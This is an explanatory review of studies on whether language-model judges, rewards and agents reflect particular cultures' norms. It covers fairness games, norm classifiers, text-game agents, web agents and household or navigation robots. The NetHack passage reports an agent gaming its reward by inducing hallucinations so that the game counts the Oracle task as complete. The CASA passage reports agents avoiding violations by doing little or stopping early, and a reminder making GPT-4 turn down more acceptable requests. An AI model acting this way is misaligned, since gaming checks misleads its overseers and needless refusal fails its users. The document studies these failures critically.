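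| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |

Some of these samples are very small, and procedures differed between sites. In Lamalera, for example, people divided packets of cigarettes to avoid the appearance of gambling. But one researcher used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, who offered 26 per cent on average, and with students in Los Angeles, who offered 48 per cent. Differences in procedure are therefore unlikely to explain the whole range.

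Nationality would be a poor guide to these norms. The Quichua and the Achuar live side by side in Ecuador and often intermarry, yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average. Among the Hadza, people in the largest camp offered 40 per cent and those in smaller camps 27 per cent. Age, sex, wealth and schooling explained little. How far a society was integrated into markets and larger settlements, and how much its economy relied on cooperation beyond the family, explained more. Together these two features accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers, although the researchers had ranked the societies on both by their own judgement.

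### What a 30 per cent minimum would cost

Suppose an agent plays as a responder among the Machiguenga and refuses any offer below 30 per cent of the money. More than three-quarters of offers there were below that level, and most were 15 or 25 per cent. A person who accepted everything would receive an average of 26 per cent per game. The agent would receive money from fewer than a quarter of the offers. If those offers averaged an even split, which fits the overall average, it would receive about 12 per cent per game.

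The sum at stake was worth 2.3 days' wages, so the agent would earn less than a third of a day's wages per game instead of about three-fifths. The proposers would lose even more. Someone who offered 15 per cent would get nothing instead of 85 per cent, even though most neighbours would have accepted the offer.

It may not be right for the agent to simply copy local responders. A person who accepts 15 per cent may still want a representative who holds out for more. If the same people played repeatedly and knew that the agent refused low offers, they might also raise their offers. Neither reason applies fully to a single anonymous game, in which a refusal cannot teach the next proposer anything, but real negotiations are seldom both one-off and anonymous.

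The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below half. Henrich and colleagues suggest that this reflects local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, perhaps at an inconvenient time or through political support, and lowers the recipient's status until they do.

An agent with a 30 per cent minimum would accept every generous offer. If offered 60 of 100 coins, it would take them, while some Au and Gnau players would refuse and get nothing. The agent would earn more money, but a minimum alone cannot capture the players' reason for refusing, because the rule also needs an upper limit. A judge model could probably apply such a rule if someone described it. GPT-3 labelled every case correctly for Kwon and colleagues' user who accepted only an equal split, and so also refused offers above half.

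In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the users' objectives set the fairness thresholds and GPT-3 mostly applied them correctly, so the results don't show GPT-3 imposing a Western idea of fairness. The failures described here are an inference about what could happen if a prompt left out the threshold and the judge had to supply one. When Kwon and colleagues left out the objective in other games, GPT-3 often made up payoffs, and its labels were close to random guesses. A more capable judge might have a firmer default, but that experiment can't show what it would be.

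### The game in other languages

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), an early attempt to simulate human responders, suggests that the default could depend heavily on the model. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate. Another model's decisions changed with the gender implied by the players' titles, which an engineer who left out the threshold probably would not have intended.

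In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four language models bargain with one another over how to divide 100 units of money. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small versions of Claude, all already old by then. They played 360 games in each of four languages (English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi) and could exchange several messages before deciding.

| Language | Average first offer | Games ending in acceptance |
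|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and first offers in Punjabi were significantly lower than in all three other languages. The responders' average earnings did not differ significantly. The average English offer is within the range for university students, although the comparison is loose because students usually get only one offer and no discussion. The five-point gap between English and Punjabi is small compared with the gaps of 30 points or more between the societies Henrich and colleagues studied.

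The cause of these differences is unclear. In each Indian-language game, the researchers told the models to speak and bargain only in that language and to "negotiate accordingly". The main English games had no such instruction, so the models may have been acting out an idea of how Punjabi speakers bargain. The main pattern remained when the researchers reworded the instruction or wrote it in the language of the game. But the study had no human players, so it can't show whether the low offers in Punjabi resemble those of Punjabi speakers or come from the models' weaker command of the language.

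*FAIRGAME* (2025), a system for testing language models in games, handles the language more carefully. Its designers translate the whole description of a game into French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, and a native speaker edits each version.

The models in Sinha and colleagues' games were players. A model that offers 38 units in Punjabi might still judge other players' offers by the same standard in every language. Researchers could test this by giving a judge model the same refusal of a 25 per cent offer in several languages, without the user's threshold, and asking whether the responder acted well. They could then train a responder on the judge's answers and compare its decisions with those of local players.

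## Who counted as human in agents called normative, moral or human-like

Between 2021 and 2023, three research teams used a language model's judgement to guide an agent and called the result normative, moral or human-aligned. The first team took its human standard from an American comic strip, the second from English-speaking crowdworkers and Reddit users, and the third from Llama 2. Developers still make this kind of claim about newer systems, and its meaning depends on which people supplied the standard and who checked the behaviour against it.

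### Goofus, Gallant and a classifier

The comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. It shows two boys in everyday situations, in which Gallant behaves properly and Goofus doesn't. Every panel is therefore already labelled, and Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used those labels in *Learning Norms from Stories*. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and trained language models to classify the behaviour as normative (in line with what society expects) or non-normative.

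The best classifier, a version of Google's BERT, matched the strip's labels for 91 per cent of the sentences held back for testing. Twenty people doing the same task matched 82 per cent. The classifier had evidently learned the strip's own standard, which people don't entirely share or can't always guess from one sentence.

Frazier and colleagues say that the values are Western, "specifically American", and suggest retraining the classifier on stories from other cultures. They also tested it on plot ideas from a 1920s writers' manual, after removing the racist and misogynistic ones. It was right 74 per cent of the time without extra training, but the people who labelled the plots were again based in the United States.

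### Three text worlds

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used this classifier to train agents in three small worlds, where they choose written commands from a list. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game and can help or annoy the other players. In Superhero World, a hero has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter than the peaceful one. In Clerk World, a post-office worker earns points for stamping forms and gives up some points to help people.

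The researchers write that Gallant behaves like an exemplary child "in western society, at the time the comics were created". They also describe the three worlds as tuned to Western ideals and offer them as a template for worlds with other norms.

The classifier needs sentences, so crowdworkers wrote three fuller descriptions of each command, and the program picked one at random whenever the command came up. For each description the classifier outputs one number for normative (N) and one for non-normative (M). The researchers tried two rewards, where R is the points the world itself gives for the action:

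$$R_1 = R \times N \qquad\qquad R_2 = R \times (N - M)$$

They also tried policy shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged. Just before the agent chooses an action, the program multiplies the agent's own score for each available one by N − M.

Suppose stamping a form is worth 1 point and the classifier gives it an N of 2 and an M of −1. The second formula then gives a reward of 3. Helping a customer is worth no points, so its reward is zero under both formulas, however highly the classifier rates it.

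This probably explains what happened in Clerk World, where agents trained on either reward hardly ever helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost points, but under the formulas as written, helping earned no normative reward. The agent with policy shaping helped far more often but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest score observed.

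The rewards worked better in Superhero World, where both the violent and peaceful routes lead to points. An agent trained on points alone preferred the violent route, while agents trained on either normative reward almost always took the peaceful one. The agent with policy shaping favoured the peaceful route less consistently. In Playground World, about 40 per cent of the actions counted were normative for two of the three methods, and the points-only agent learned to skip normative actions.

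The researchers judged the agents' behaviour themselves, without outside raters, using lists of actions they had drawn up. Outside Superhero World, they counted an action as normative if the task did not require it and it did not make the task fail. Taken literally, this rule would count annoying a teammate as normative, so the 40 per cent figure may partly measure how often the agent did things unrelated to the task.

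The classifier's scores are also odd. These are its averages over the crowdworkers' descriptions, converted to a common scale.

| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
| Avoid the meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | +0.148 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
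| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Walking south scored worse than beating an informant, and shooting the robbers scored slightly better than getting them to surrender. That order more likely comes from the crowdworkers' wording, and from a classifier trained on children's daily lives with no examples of bank robbers, than from American values. When the researchers trained agents on each set of descriptions separately, two sets produced mostly peaceful superheroes and the third produced one that mixed peaceful and violent actions. The agents therefore learned from a distorted version of the comic strip's narrow standard.

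### The same strip in 2025

Researchers still use the strip. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) added 819 pictures to the sentences and called the result an ideal dataset for training socially normative agents. However, they trained only classifiers on it. Their best text classifier matched the strip's labels 94 per cent of the time.

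They also wanted to label each action with the principle behind it, such as "be responsible", chosen from a list of 27. They first asked 150 crowdworkers, all from English-speaking countries, to label 400 panels. Agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54), partly because the principles meant different things to different people. The researchers had GPT-4o choose two principles for each panel instead. People who reviewed 100 of its answers accepted at least one of the two principles in 93 per cent of cases and both in 61 per cent.

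Using GPT-4o made the labels more consistent but removed the crowdworkers' disagreement from the data. GPT-4o also did not decide whether an action was right, because the prompt already included the strip's verdict. The 2025 paper presents the strip as a guide to society's principles and doesn't repeat the earlier warnings that those principles are Western.

### A moral filter for 25 adventure games

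In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. The games have 1,838 locations in total, compared with 12 in the three Goofus and Gallant worlds. The researchers named the collection Jiminy Cricket, after Pinocchio's conscience. When experts completed the games by the quickest route, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral by the researchers' labels.

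A group of graduate and undergraduate students produced the labels, spending six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code. They marked actions as good or bad, for the agent or for others, in three degrees. Killing or torturing someone is a third-degree harm, theft and unwelcome kissing are second-degree, and lying, eavesdropping and crude language are first-degree. Gambling and intoxication count as minor harm to oneself, and entering a relationship is among the greatest goods.

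The labelling scheme draws on law and moral philosophy, and the thinkers cited for it, from Aristotle and Justinian to Kant and Rawls, all belong to the Western tradition. Two annotators who labelled the same 42 scenes agreed on the category every time and on the degree 95 per cent of the time. Their agreement shows that the scheme is easy to apply, but not that people elsewhere would have drawn up the same one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that moral norms differ across cultures and strongly discourage using their labels in deployed systems.

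They used these labels mainly for scoring the agents. To steer an agent, they used a separate moral model, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on moral judgements. The agent estimates a value Q for each action a in context c. The moral model reads the action as a short sentence beginning with "I" and returns a score f for how immoral it is. If f is above a threshold τ, the program subtracts 10 from the action's value:

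$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

The last term is 1 when the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 10 effectively bans the action. The moral model isn't given the situation or the consequences, so it gives "I open the door." the same score in the agent's own home as in a stranger's. This is policy shaping rather than a reward, as it was for the post-office agent that helped people. The researchers also tested a version closer to a language-model reward, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action.

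| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No moral model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| 0.5 off the reward for flagged actions | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban on flagged actions | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Ban based on the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The immorality score adds up the severity of all the harm an agent does to others. The paper's text says that the moral model's ban reduced this score by 64 per cent and lowered it in 23 of the 25 games, but its tables show a reduction of 39 per cent, in 22 games. The higher figure seems to come from dividing the drop by the new score instead of the old one, an error the paper repeats with another result. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for half of the drop, and the average immorality score across the other 23 fell by about a quarter. This is still a real improvement, and the agent lost almost no points.

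The score fell almost to zero when the ban was based on the students' labels, so most of the immorality that remained under the moral model came from its disagreements with the students. Many of these disagreements were probably the model's mistakes, since it was right on only 63.4 per cent of a hard set of moral questions. Others may reflect real differences between the students' standard and that of the people whose judgements trained the model.

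### The people behind the ETHICS labels

Those people had labelled ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that an overlapping team introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The moral model learned from its commonsense morality section, which includes about 10,000 scenarios of one or two sentences. Crowdworkers wrote these short scenarios in pairs, with the narrator doing something clearly wrong in only one of the two. Five other workers relabelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. They recruited English-speaking workers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

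Another 11,000 or so scenarios are longer and come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement, but the votes don't show where the voters lived.

One version of the game-playing agent used a different section of ETHICS, in which workers ranked experiences by how pleasant they were. This section's standard was explicitly national, as the workers ranked from the perspective of "a typical person from the US".

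To check the labels on the short commonsense scenarios in another country, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking crowdworkers in India label each scenario in the test set. The majority verdict matched the original label 93.9 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings rather than from different values.

This is good evidence that the clearest cases are not specific to the three original countries. But *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* describes ETHICS as a whole as having "high cross-cultural agreement". The check covered only one other country and left out the Reddit posts and the four other sections. A scenario also counted as a full match even if only six of the ten Indian workers agreed with the label.

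The researchers' selection of scenarios also made agreement more likely. They avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and discarded anything the original workers disagreed about. This did not remove assumptions that the whole group shared. If all five workers thought it rude to clear plates while others were eating, the scenario would stay in, even if people elsewhere consider it attentive.

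### Llama 2 as a judge of NetHack

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a general language model as the judge and collected no moral labels. Their agent plays NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that sometimes displays short messages, such as "The door opens." or "You hit the newt." The researchers gathered messages from an earlier agent's games and had the chat version of Llama 2 compare them in pairs and prefer one, the other or neither. The default prompt hinted at what good play involves, including killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon.

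From these comparisons they trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, and converted its score r for a message m into the agent's reward:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)\,/\,N(m)^{b} & \text{if } r(m) \ge \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here ε is a minimum score, N(m) is how many times the message has appeared in the current game, and b sets how fast the reward shrinks with repetition. If b is 1, a message worth one point earns half a point the second time it appears and a third of a point the third time. This discourages the agent from repeatedly opening and closing the same door.

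An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, while the score-trained agent rushed down into danger. Klissarov and colleagues say this survival-oriented style is closer to how a person plays. As further evidence of human alignment, they report that agents trained with Motif were less likely to kill their pet. They add that Llama 2 favoured messages about exploration, as people intuitively would.

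The comparison of playing styles covers three agents and no human players, so the claim that an agent plays like a person rests largely on the researchers' own idea of how people play. In NetHack, the pet fights beside the player, and the game penalises anyone who kills it. An agent could therefore spare its pet because doing so helps it survive, rather than because Llama 2's preferences reflect kindness to animals.

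Motif's reward may also have the tilt towards American opinion that Ryan and colleagues found in a chat version of Llama 2, but it would rarely show in rewards for messages about doors and newts.

The behaviour also depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, the agent killed 150 per cent more monsters than with a prompt that gave no information about the game. In another task, the agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon, and the researchers combined Llama 2's reward with a reward from the game for success. The agent learned to stay near the entrance, kill a certain monster and eat its body, which causes hallucinations. It then waited until another creature looked like the Oracle, and the game counted the task as complete. When the researchers reworded the prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning, the agent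 went down to look for the Oracle as intended. The label "human-aligned" therefore applies to the behaviour produced by one prompt and one combination of rewards, and may not hold for others.

### Competence, harm and manners

The behaviour that these studies count in the agents' favour ranges from skill that any player needs to manners that may be local.

| | General competence | Avoiding serious harm | Manners and customs |
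|---|---|---|---|
| Goofus and Gallant | Stopping the robbery, stamping forms | Not shooting the robbers or beating the informant | Paying attention in a meeting, not interrupting |
| Jiminy Cricket | Earning points in the games | Not killing, torturing or stealing | Not using crude language or eavesdropping |
| Motif | Staying alive, gaining experience, exploring | Possibly sparing the pet | Not measured |

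Motif's evidence is mostly about competence. NetHack players from any culture need to stay alive, so an agent that survives longer resembles a skilled player from anywhere. The claim that the agent is human-like is therefore fairly safe across cultures, but the result provides little evidence about values.

The standards on serious harm in the two other studies may well hold in many places, and the check in India gives this some support for Jiminy Cricket. The evidence is much weaker for manners. Gallant's good behaviour in a team meeting is an American magazine's idea of how a child should act, and nobody from another society judged it in Al Nahian and colleagues' 2021 study.

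Jiminy Cricket's score combines serious harm and bad manners in one total, in which three crude remarks count as much as one murder. Third-degree acts, the most serious kind, contributed only 0.054 to the main agent's score of 1.90. Nearly all the rest came from lesser acts, which range from theft and injury to lying and rudeness, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. An agent could therefore improve its score mainly by learning the crowdworkers' manners.

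The same problem arises when developers of newer systems report agreement with "human ratings", as Ding did in 2026 for rewards based on rubrics. A high correlation shows only that the scores match those particular raters' judgments. When nobody specifies which humans are meant, the default can be narrow, as Atari and colleagues found for GPT.

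## How agents behave where local norms differ

Language-model agents usually follow a local custom when someone states it but often overlook it otherwise. Almost all the evidence for this comes from prompted agents, which read instructions before choosing what to do. It may not apply to agents trained on a language-model reward, because their behavior is already set when they enter a household. It therefore matters whether the language model in each study was the agent, a planner that wrote out a robot's actions, or a judge whose judgments became a reward or penalty.

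### Buying a gift in another country

*Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) used language models as agents that read web pages and choose what to do next. Its benchmark, CASA, covers 17 countries and two kinds of site, an online shop and a discussion forum. GPT-4o wrote the users' requests, and three native speakers from each country checked the norms behind them.

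Of the 1,225 requests, 618 conflict with a local norm and 607 don't. In one that conflicts, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby, although a clock is an unlucky gift there. The matching acceptable request is for a baby blanket. When a request conflicts with a norm, the agent should point this out and suggest a change.

In another 622 tests, which the researchers call observations, the problem is on the web page instead. For example, the user asks only for a gift, and the shop sells only loud clocks. The agent passes if it stops or looks for more information, and fails if it picks a clock.

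The researchers also gave the same models the 618 problematic requests in an ordinary chat, with no website to operate. GPT-4o judged whether each reply recognised the norm.

| Share of problems noticed | Chatbot, shopping | Chatbot, forum | Web agent, shopping | Web agent, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 22.0% | 46.9% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 51.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
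| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 40.8% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.2% | 53.4% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

The models evidently had knowledge about these norms that they did not use when acting as agents. Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents focus on finding the keywords they need for the task. In their abstract, they report agents' awareness as under 10 per cent, which is true of every figure here except GPT-3.5's in shopping.

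The abstract also reports that agents went along with misleading pages over 40 per cent of the time, but only four of the eight results for the untuned models are that high. GPT-4o did worst, failing 46 per cent of the shop tests and 57 per cent of the forum tests, while GPT-4o-mini failed only 15 per cent of the forum tests.

The researchers gave the agents a general reminder that a request might be impossible because it violated a cultural or social norm, along with two examples. GPT-4 then noticed more of the problems (32 per cent of those in shopping requests and 53 per cent of those in forum requests). But it became less helpful with acceptable shopping requests (down from 91 to 72 per cent) and accepted misleading forum comments more often (up from 43 to 52 per cent).

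Training GPT-3.5 on 10,000 cultural examples cut its violations in the online shop from 25 to 7 per cent. But when the researchers read the successful runs, they found that the agent had often just searched for a phrase from the request or stopped too early, and an agent that does little has few chances to violate a norm. Even GPT-4o, the best model they tried, completed only 9.6 per cent of ordinary tasks on the same kinds of site.

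GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did exceptionally well on requests about the United States, probably because of their training data. All the requests were in English, though, and Qiu and colleagues compared only ten of GPT-4o's verdicts per measure with human verdicts. Agreement was almost perfect for awareness but only moderate for helpfulness (a correlation of 0.51).

These results are now mainly of historical interest because web agents have improved greatly since 2024. A brief search found no repeat of the test with current agents. The nearest newer work examines models that answer questions instead of operating a website. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) hides a culturally sensitive detail in an ordinary request, for ten country-language pairs, and measures whether the model notices. *CultureForest* (2026), with 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, supports the explanation that models know more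 than they use. It found that models had substantial cultural knowledge but that their ability to apply it limited their performance, and that extra reasoning before answering helped only a little.

### Unspoken norms in a simulated street and home

A robot has the same difficulty with what it sees. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners. Each planner received a first-person picture of a simulated scene and an everyday goal, and wrote a list of actions. It could reach the goal politely or rudely, for example by using a pedestrian crossing or walking straight across the road. The instructions did not mention the norm.

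Over 1,650 trials, the planners reached the goal 67.4 per cent of the time but followed the norm only 24.7 per cent. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm. In the scenes about washing a used dish, they reached the goal in 65 per cent of trials and never washed the dish.

Compliance rose to 43.9 per cent when the researchers named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8 per cent when they stated the exact rule. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47 to 13 per cent of trials, but cases where the planner sacrificed the goal for the norm, or the reverse, rose from 7 to 22 per cent. This suggests that knowing a rule and fitting it into a plan are separate skills.

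Zhao and colleagues then tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Added to the instructions | Goal achieved | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A description of the relevant objects and positions | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Giving the planner general norms from a database of 150,000 entries made almost no difference, whereas a plain description of the scene worked nearly as well as the rule. The planner's main difficulty was therefore recognizing which details mattered. The descriptions probably gave it hints, since a person chose which details to include. This result is discouraging for engineers who hope to adapt a robot by giving it a large collection of local customs.

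The study doesn't compare cultures. Zhao and colleagues chose its rules, which include queueing, giving priority to elders and staying out of private rooms, and they call them "neither exhaustive nor culturally universal". A planner that followed a different local custom would fail. But the planners also broke rules that most people anywhere would recognise, such as respecting other people's belongings. Much of the failure therefore has nothing to do with which culture's norms they had learned.

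### Household rules in reverse

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, tested the opposite situation, in which the robot has the rules in writing. A vision-language model controlled a simulated household robot and was given its camera view, what people said and a list of household rules. In one set of 100 episodes, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. Six of the seven leading models passed between 77 and 87 per cent of these episodes, while the much older GPT-4o passed 37 per cent.

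A model could pass because it already knew Korean customs. To check this, the researchers reversed the rule in 11 episodes, for example by requiring the robot to serve children before elders. They tested seven models, which gave 77 model-episode pairs. The robot passed under the original rule in 57 pairs, and in 56 of those it also passed under the reversed rule.

If the models had relied on what they had learned about Seollal, or on a general respect for age, most of those 56 would have failed. The written rule evidently outweighed any default the models had about who eats first. A single sentence in the instructions may therefore be enough for a family that wants its grandmother served first.

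The result is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a family that never writes down its serving rule. Suppose that, without instructions, one model serves elders first and another serves whoever sits nearest. Both will follow a written rule, whether it puts children or elders first, so they would score the same on the reversal test even though they would behave very differently in a home without written rules. To find each model's default, researchers would have to remove the rule and see whom the robot serves first.

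The 56 out of 57 figure also leaves out the 20 pairs that failed under the original rules, so it isn't an overall success rate. Kim and colleagues point out that varying one family's stated rules does not show that the models would cope with other households or cultures.

Readiness to follow a written rule can also be a weakness. *The Culture Within* (2026) uses 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, and some of the scenarios include a false statement about local custom. For example, a prompt might say that people open gifts as soon as they receive them, in a country where they wait. The study examines why models then abandon answers they had previously got right. A model should defer to a family describing its own customs but not to an outdated guidebook, and it may not be able to tell from the text alone which one it is reading.

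### A model's opinion as a planning cost

*VLM-Social-Nav* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model to guide a real robot as it moved. The system converted the model's output into a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. This method is the closest of these to a language-model reward, but it involves no training. The planner recalculates the cost as the robot drives and picks the movement with the lowest cost.

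The total cost of a movement has three parts:

$$C = \alpha\, C_{\text{goal}} + \beta\, C_{\text{obst}} + \gamma\, C_{\text{social}}$$

The first part is low when the robot heads for its goal, the second when it avoids obstacles, and the third when it moves as a polite person would. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. To calculate the social part, the program sends GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, the camera image and the robot's current movement. The model replies with a direction and a change of speed, such as right and slower. The program turns this into a recommended speed $v_h$ and turning rate $w_h$, and compares every movement the robot could make with them:

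$$C_{\text{social}} = w_l\,|v - v_h| + w_a\,|w - w_h|$$

Here v and w are the speed and turning rate of the movement under consideration, and $w_l$ and $w_a$ are weights.

Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a person at 0.28 metres per second, and the advice to slow down and go right becomes a speed of 0.18 and a turning rate of −0.3 (right turns are negative). With both weights at 1, following the advice has a social cost of 0. Carrying on unchanged has a social cost of 0.4, made up of 0.1 for speed and 0.3 for direction. Slowing down and turning left has a social cost of 0.6, so where people pass on the left, the most polite of these three movements gets the highest social cost.

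That preference for the right was in the prompt, which reminded the model to move right when passing a person. Song and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for countries where people keep left. As in the Seollal episodes, someone has to know the local rule and write it down, but the change takes effect immediately because there is no trained policy to undo.

In four indoor situations, such as meeting a person in a narrow doorway, the method raised the average success rate by at least 27 per cent compared with two other navigation methods. People in a user study also rated its behaviour as the most socially acceptable. GPT-4V took about three seconds to reply, so the program queried it only when the camera detected a person, a gesture or a door.

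The model recommends a direction and a speed but no distance, so the social cost doesn't directly control how close the robot comes to anyone. A judge model would first have to estimate that distance from a picture, and small models do this badly. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) tested three open models with two to four billion parameters on 1,243 images from a robot's camera. The models had to assign each image one of four danger levels, based on the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones of personal space.

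All three scored close to random guessing, even after further training. With a detailed prompt, one version of Qwen detected 79 per cent of the most dangerous scenes but also raised many false alarms. Rudas and Kuzmenko did not test larger models, which may well do better.

Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EGONORMIA*, tested larger models with multiple-choice questions about what a person in a video should do next. Personal space was one of seven topics. The best model got 54 per cent right, compared with 92 per cent for people, though these models are now old. The team kept only answers that two people had agreed on or that the team had resolved itself, so the questions can't measure how a model handles a situation that different societies judge differently.

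### One distance in two countries

Personal space is one of the few manners for which comparable data exist for many countries. For *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues surveyed nearly 9,000 people in 42 countries. According to *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?*, participants saw two figures at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come before they felt uncomfortable.

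The average distance people preferred to keep from a stranger ranged from about 80 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania, with England near the middle at about a metre, according to the British Psychological Society. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) gives the American average as about 89 centimetres (35 inches).

Engineers sometimes use a single distance everywhere. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) built a system for a mobile rubbish bin in a university café. A vision-language model decides whether the robot should approach someone, and the program consults it when either of two events occurs, one of which is the robot coming within 1.2 metres of a person. They took this figure from Hall's zones, and people in the café also tended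 to look up at the robot from about that distance.

Suppose a robot always stops 1.2 metres from a stranger. The average Romanian would want it 20 centimetres further away, while the average Argentinian would be comfortable with it 40 centimetres closer. How many people would mind also depends on how much people within a country differ. If answers in Romania and Argentina followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation as in Croatia, 29 centimetres, a fixed distance would be too close for the following shares of people.

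| Robot stops at | Too close in Romania | Too close in Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 98% | 50% |
| 1.0 m | 92% | 24% |
| 1.2 m | 76% | 8% |
| 1.4 m | 50% | 2% |

A robot that stands 1.2 metres away to suit most Argentinians would therefore be too close for three-quarters of Romanians. Moving it back to 1.4 metres would help in Romania without making Argentinians much less comfortable, since respondents gave only the smallest distance they would accept. A robot that stands farther away may still seem cold or be hard to hear, but the survey didn't cover that.

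Most countries are closer together than Romania and Argentina, the most extreme pair. *Seat Choice in a Crowded Café*, a study of where people choose to sit, cites the same survey as evidence of "fairly strong agreement among countries". Based on the Croatian figures, two people picked at random from the same country would differ by about 32 centimetres on average, three times the gap between the English and American averages. For most pairs of countries, a robot would gain more from noticing that someone has stepped back than from knowing their nationality.

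The figures may not apply to robots. *Cultural differences in how an engagement seeking robot should approach a group of people* reports an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches from a robot than Americans did, but Argentinians answered much as Americans did, although they had accepted the shortest distances between people. *Cultural Compass* (2026) cites earlier research which concluded that people expect different things of AI agents than of other people, and that these expectations also vary by culture. A judge model that has learned manners from human text could therefore misjudge how Argentinians want a robot to behave, even if it is right about how they treat each other.

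### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained an agent on a language model's judgement and then asked people in different countries what they thought of its behaviour. A brief search of recent preprints found no such experiment either. The closest is *CRISP* (2026), which trained two small reward models to score how culturally appropriate an answer is. These were better than general reward models at picking the best of several answers, but picking answers did not change the model that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark, trained models on rewards, but they tested what the models knew about cultures, not how people from those cultures would judge the models' behaviour.

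Results for prompted agents are a poor substitute for results for reward-trained ones, and could mislead in either direction. A prompted robot reads the household's rules just before it acts, which is why reversing a rule reversed its behaviour. A policy trained to serve elders first will keep doing so unless its designers also trained it to read and obey a rule. Training can also turn a slight preference into a fixed habit, as the calculations for the Ultimatum Game suggest. For both reasons, a reward-trained agent could fit unfamiliar households worse than the prompted ones do.

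A judge model could also do better than the agents. In CASA, the models detected far more problems as chatbots than as agents carrying out a task, and a judge's role is closer to the chatbot's. It doesn't have to clear the table itself, and it can be asked directly whether the robot was polite. Its rewards might teach an agent to wash the dish or wait its turn, which the prompted planners in NormAct rarely did unless reminded. Nobody has measured whether the agent would also learn one society's idea of politeness.

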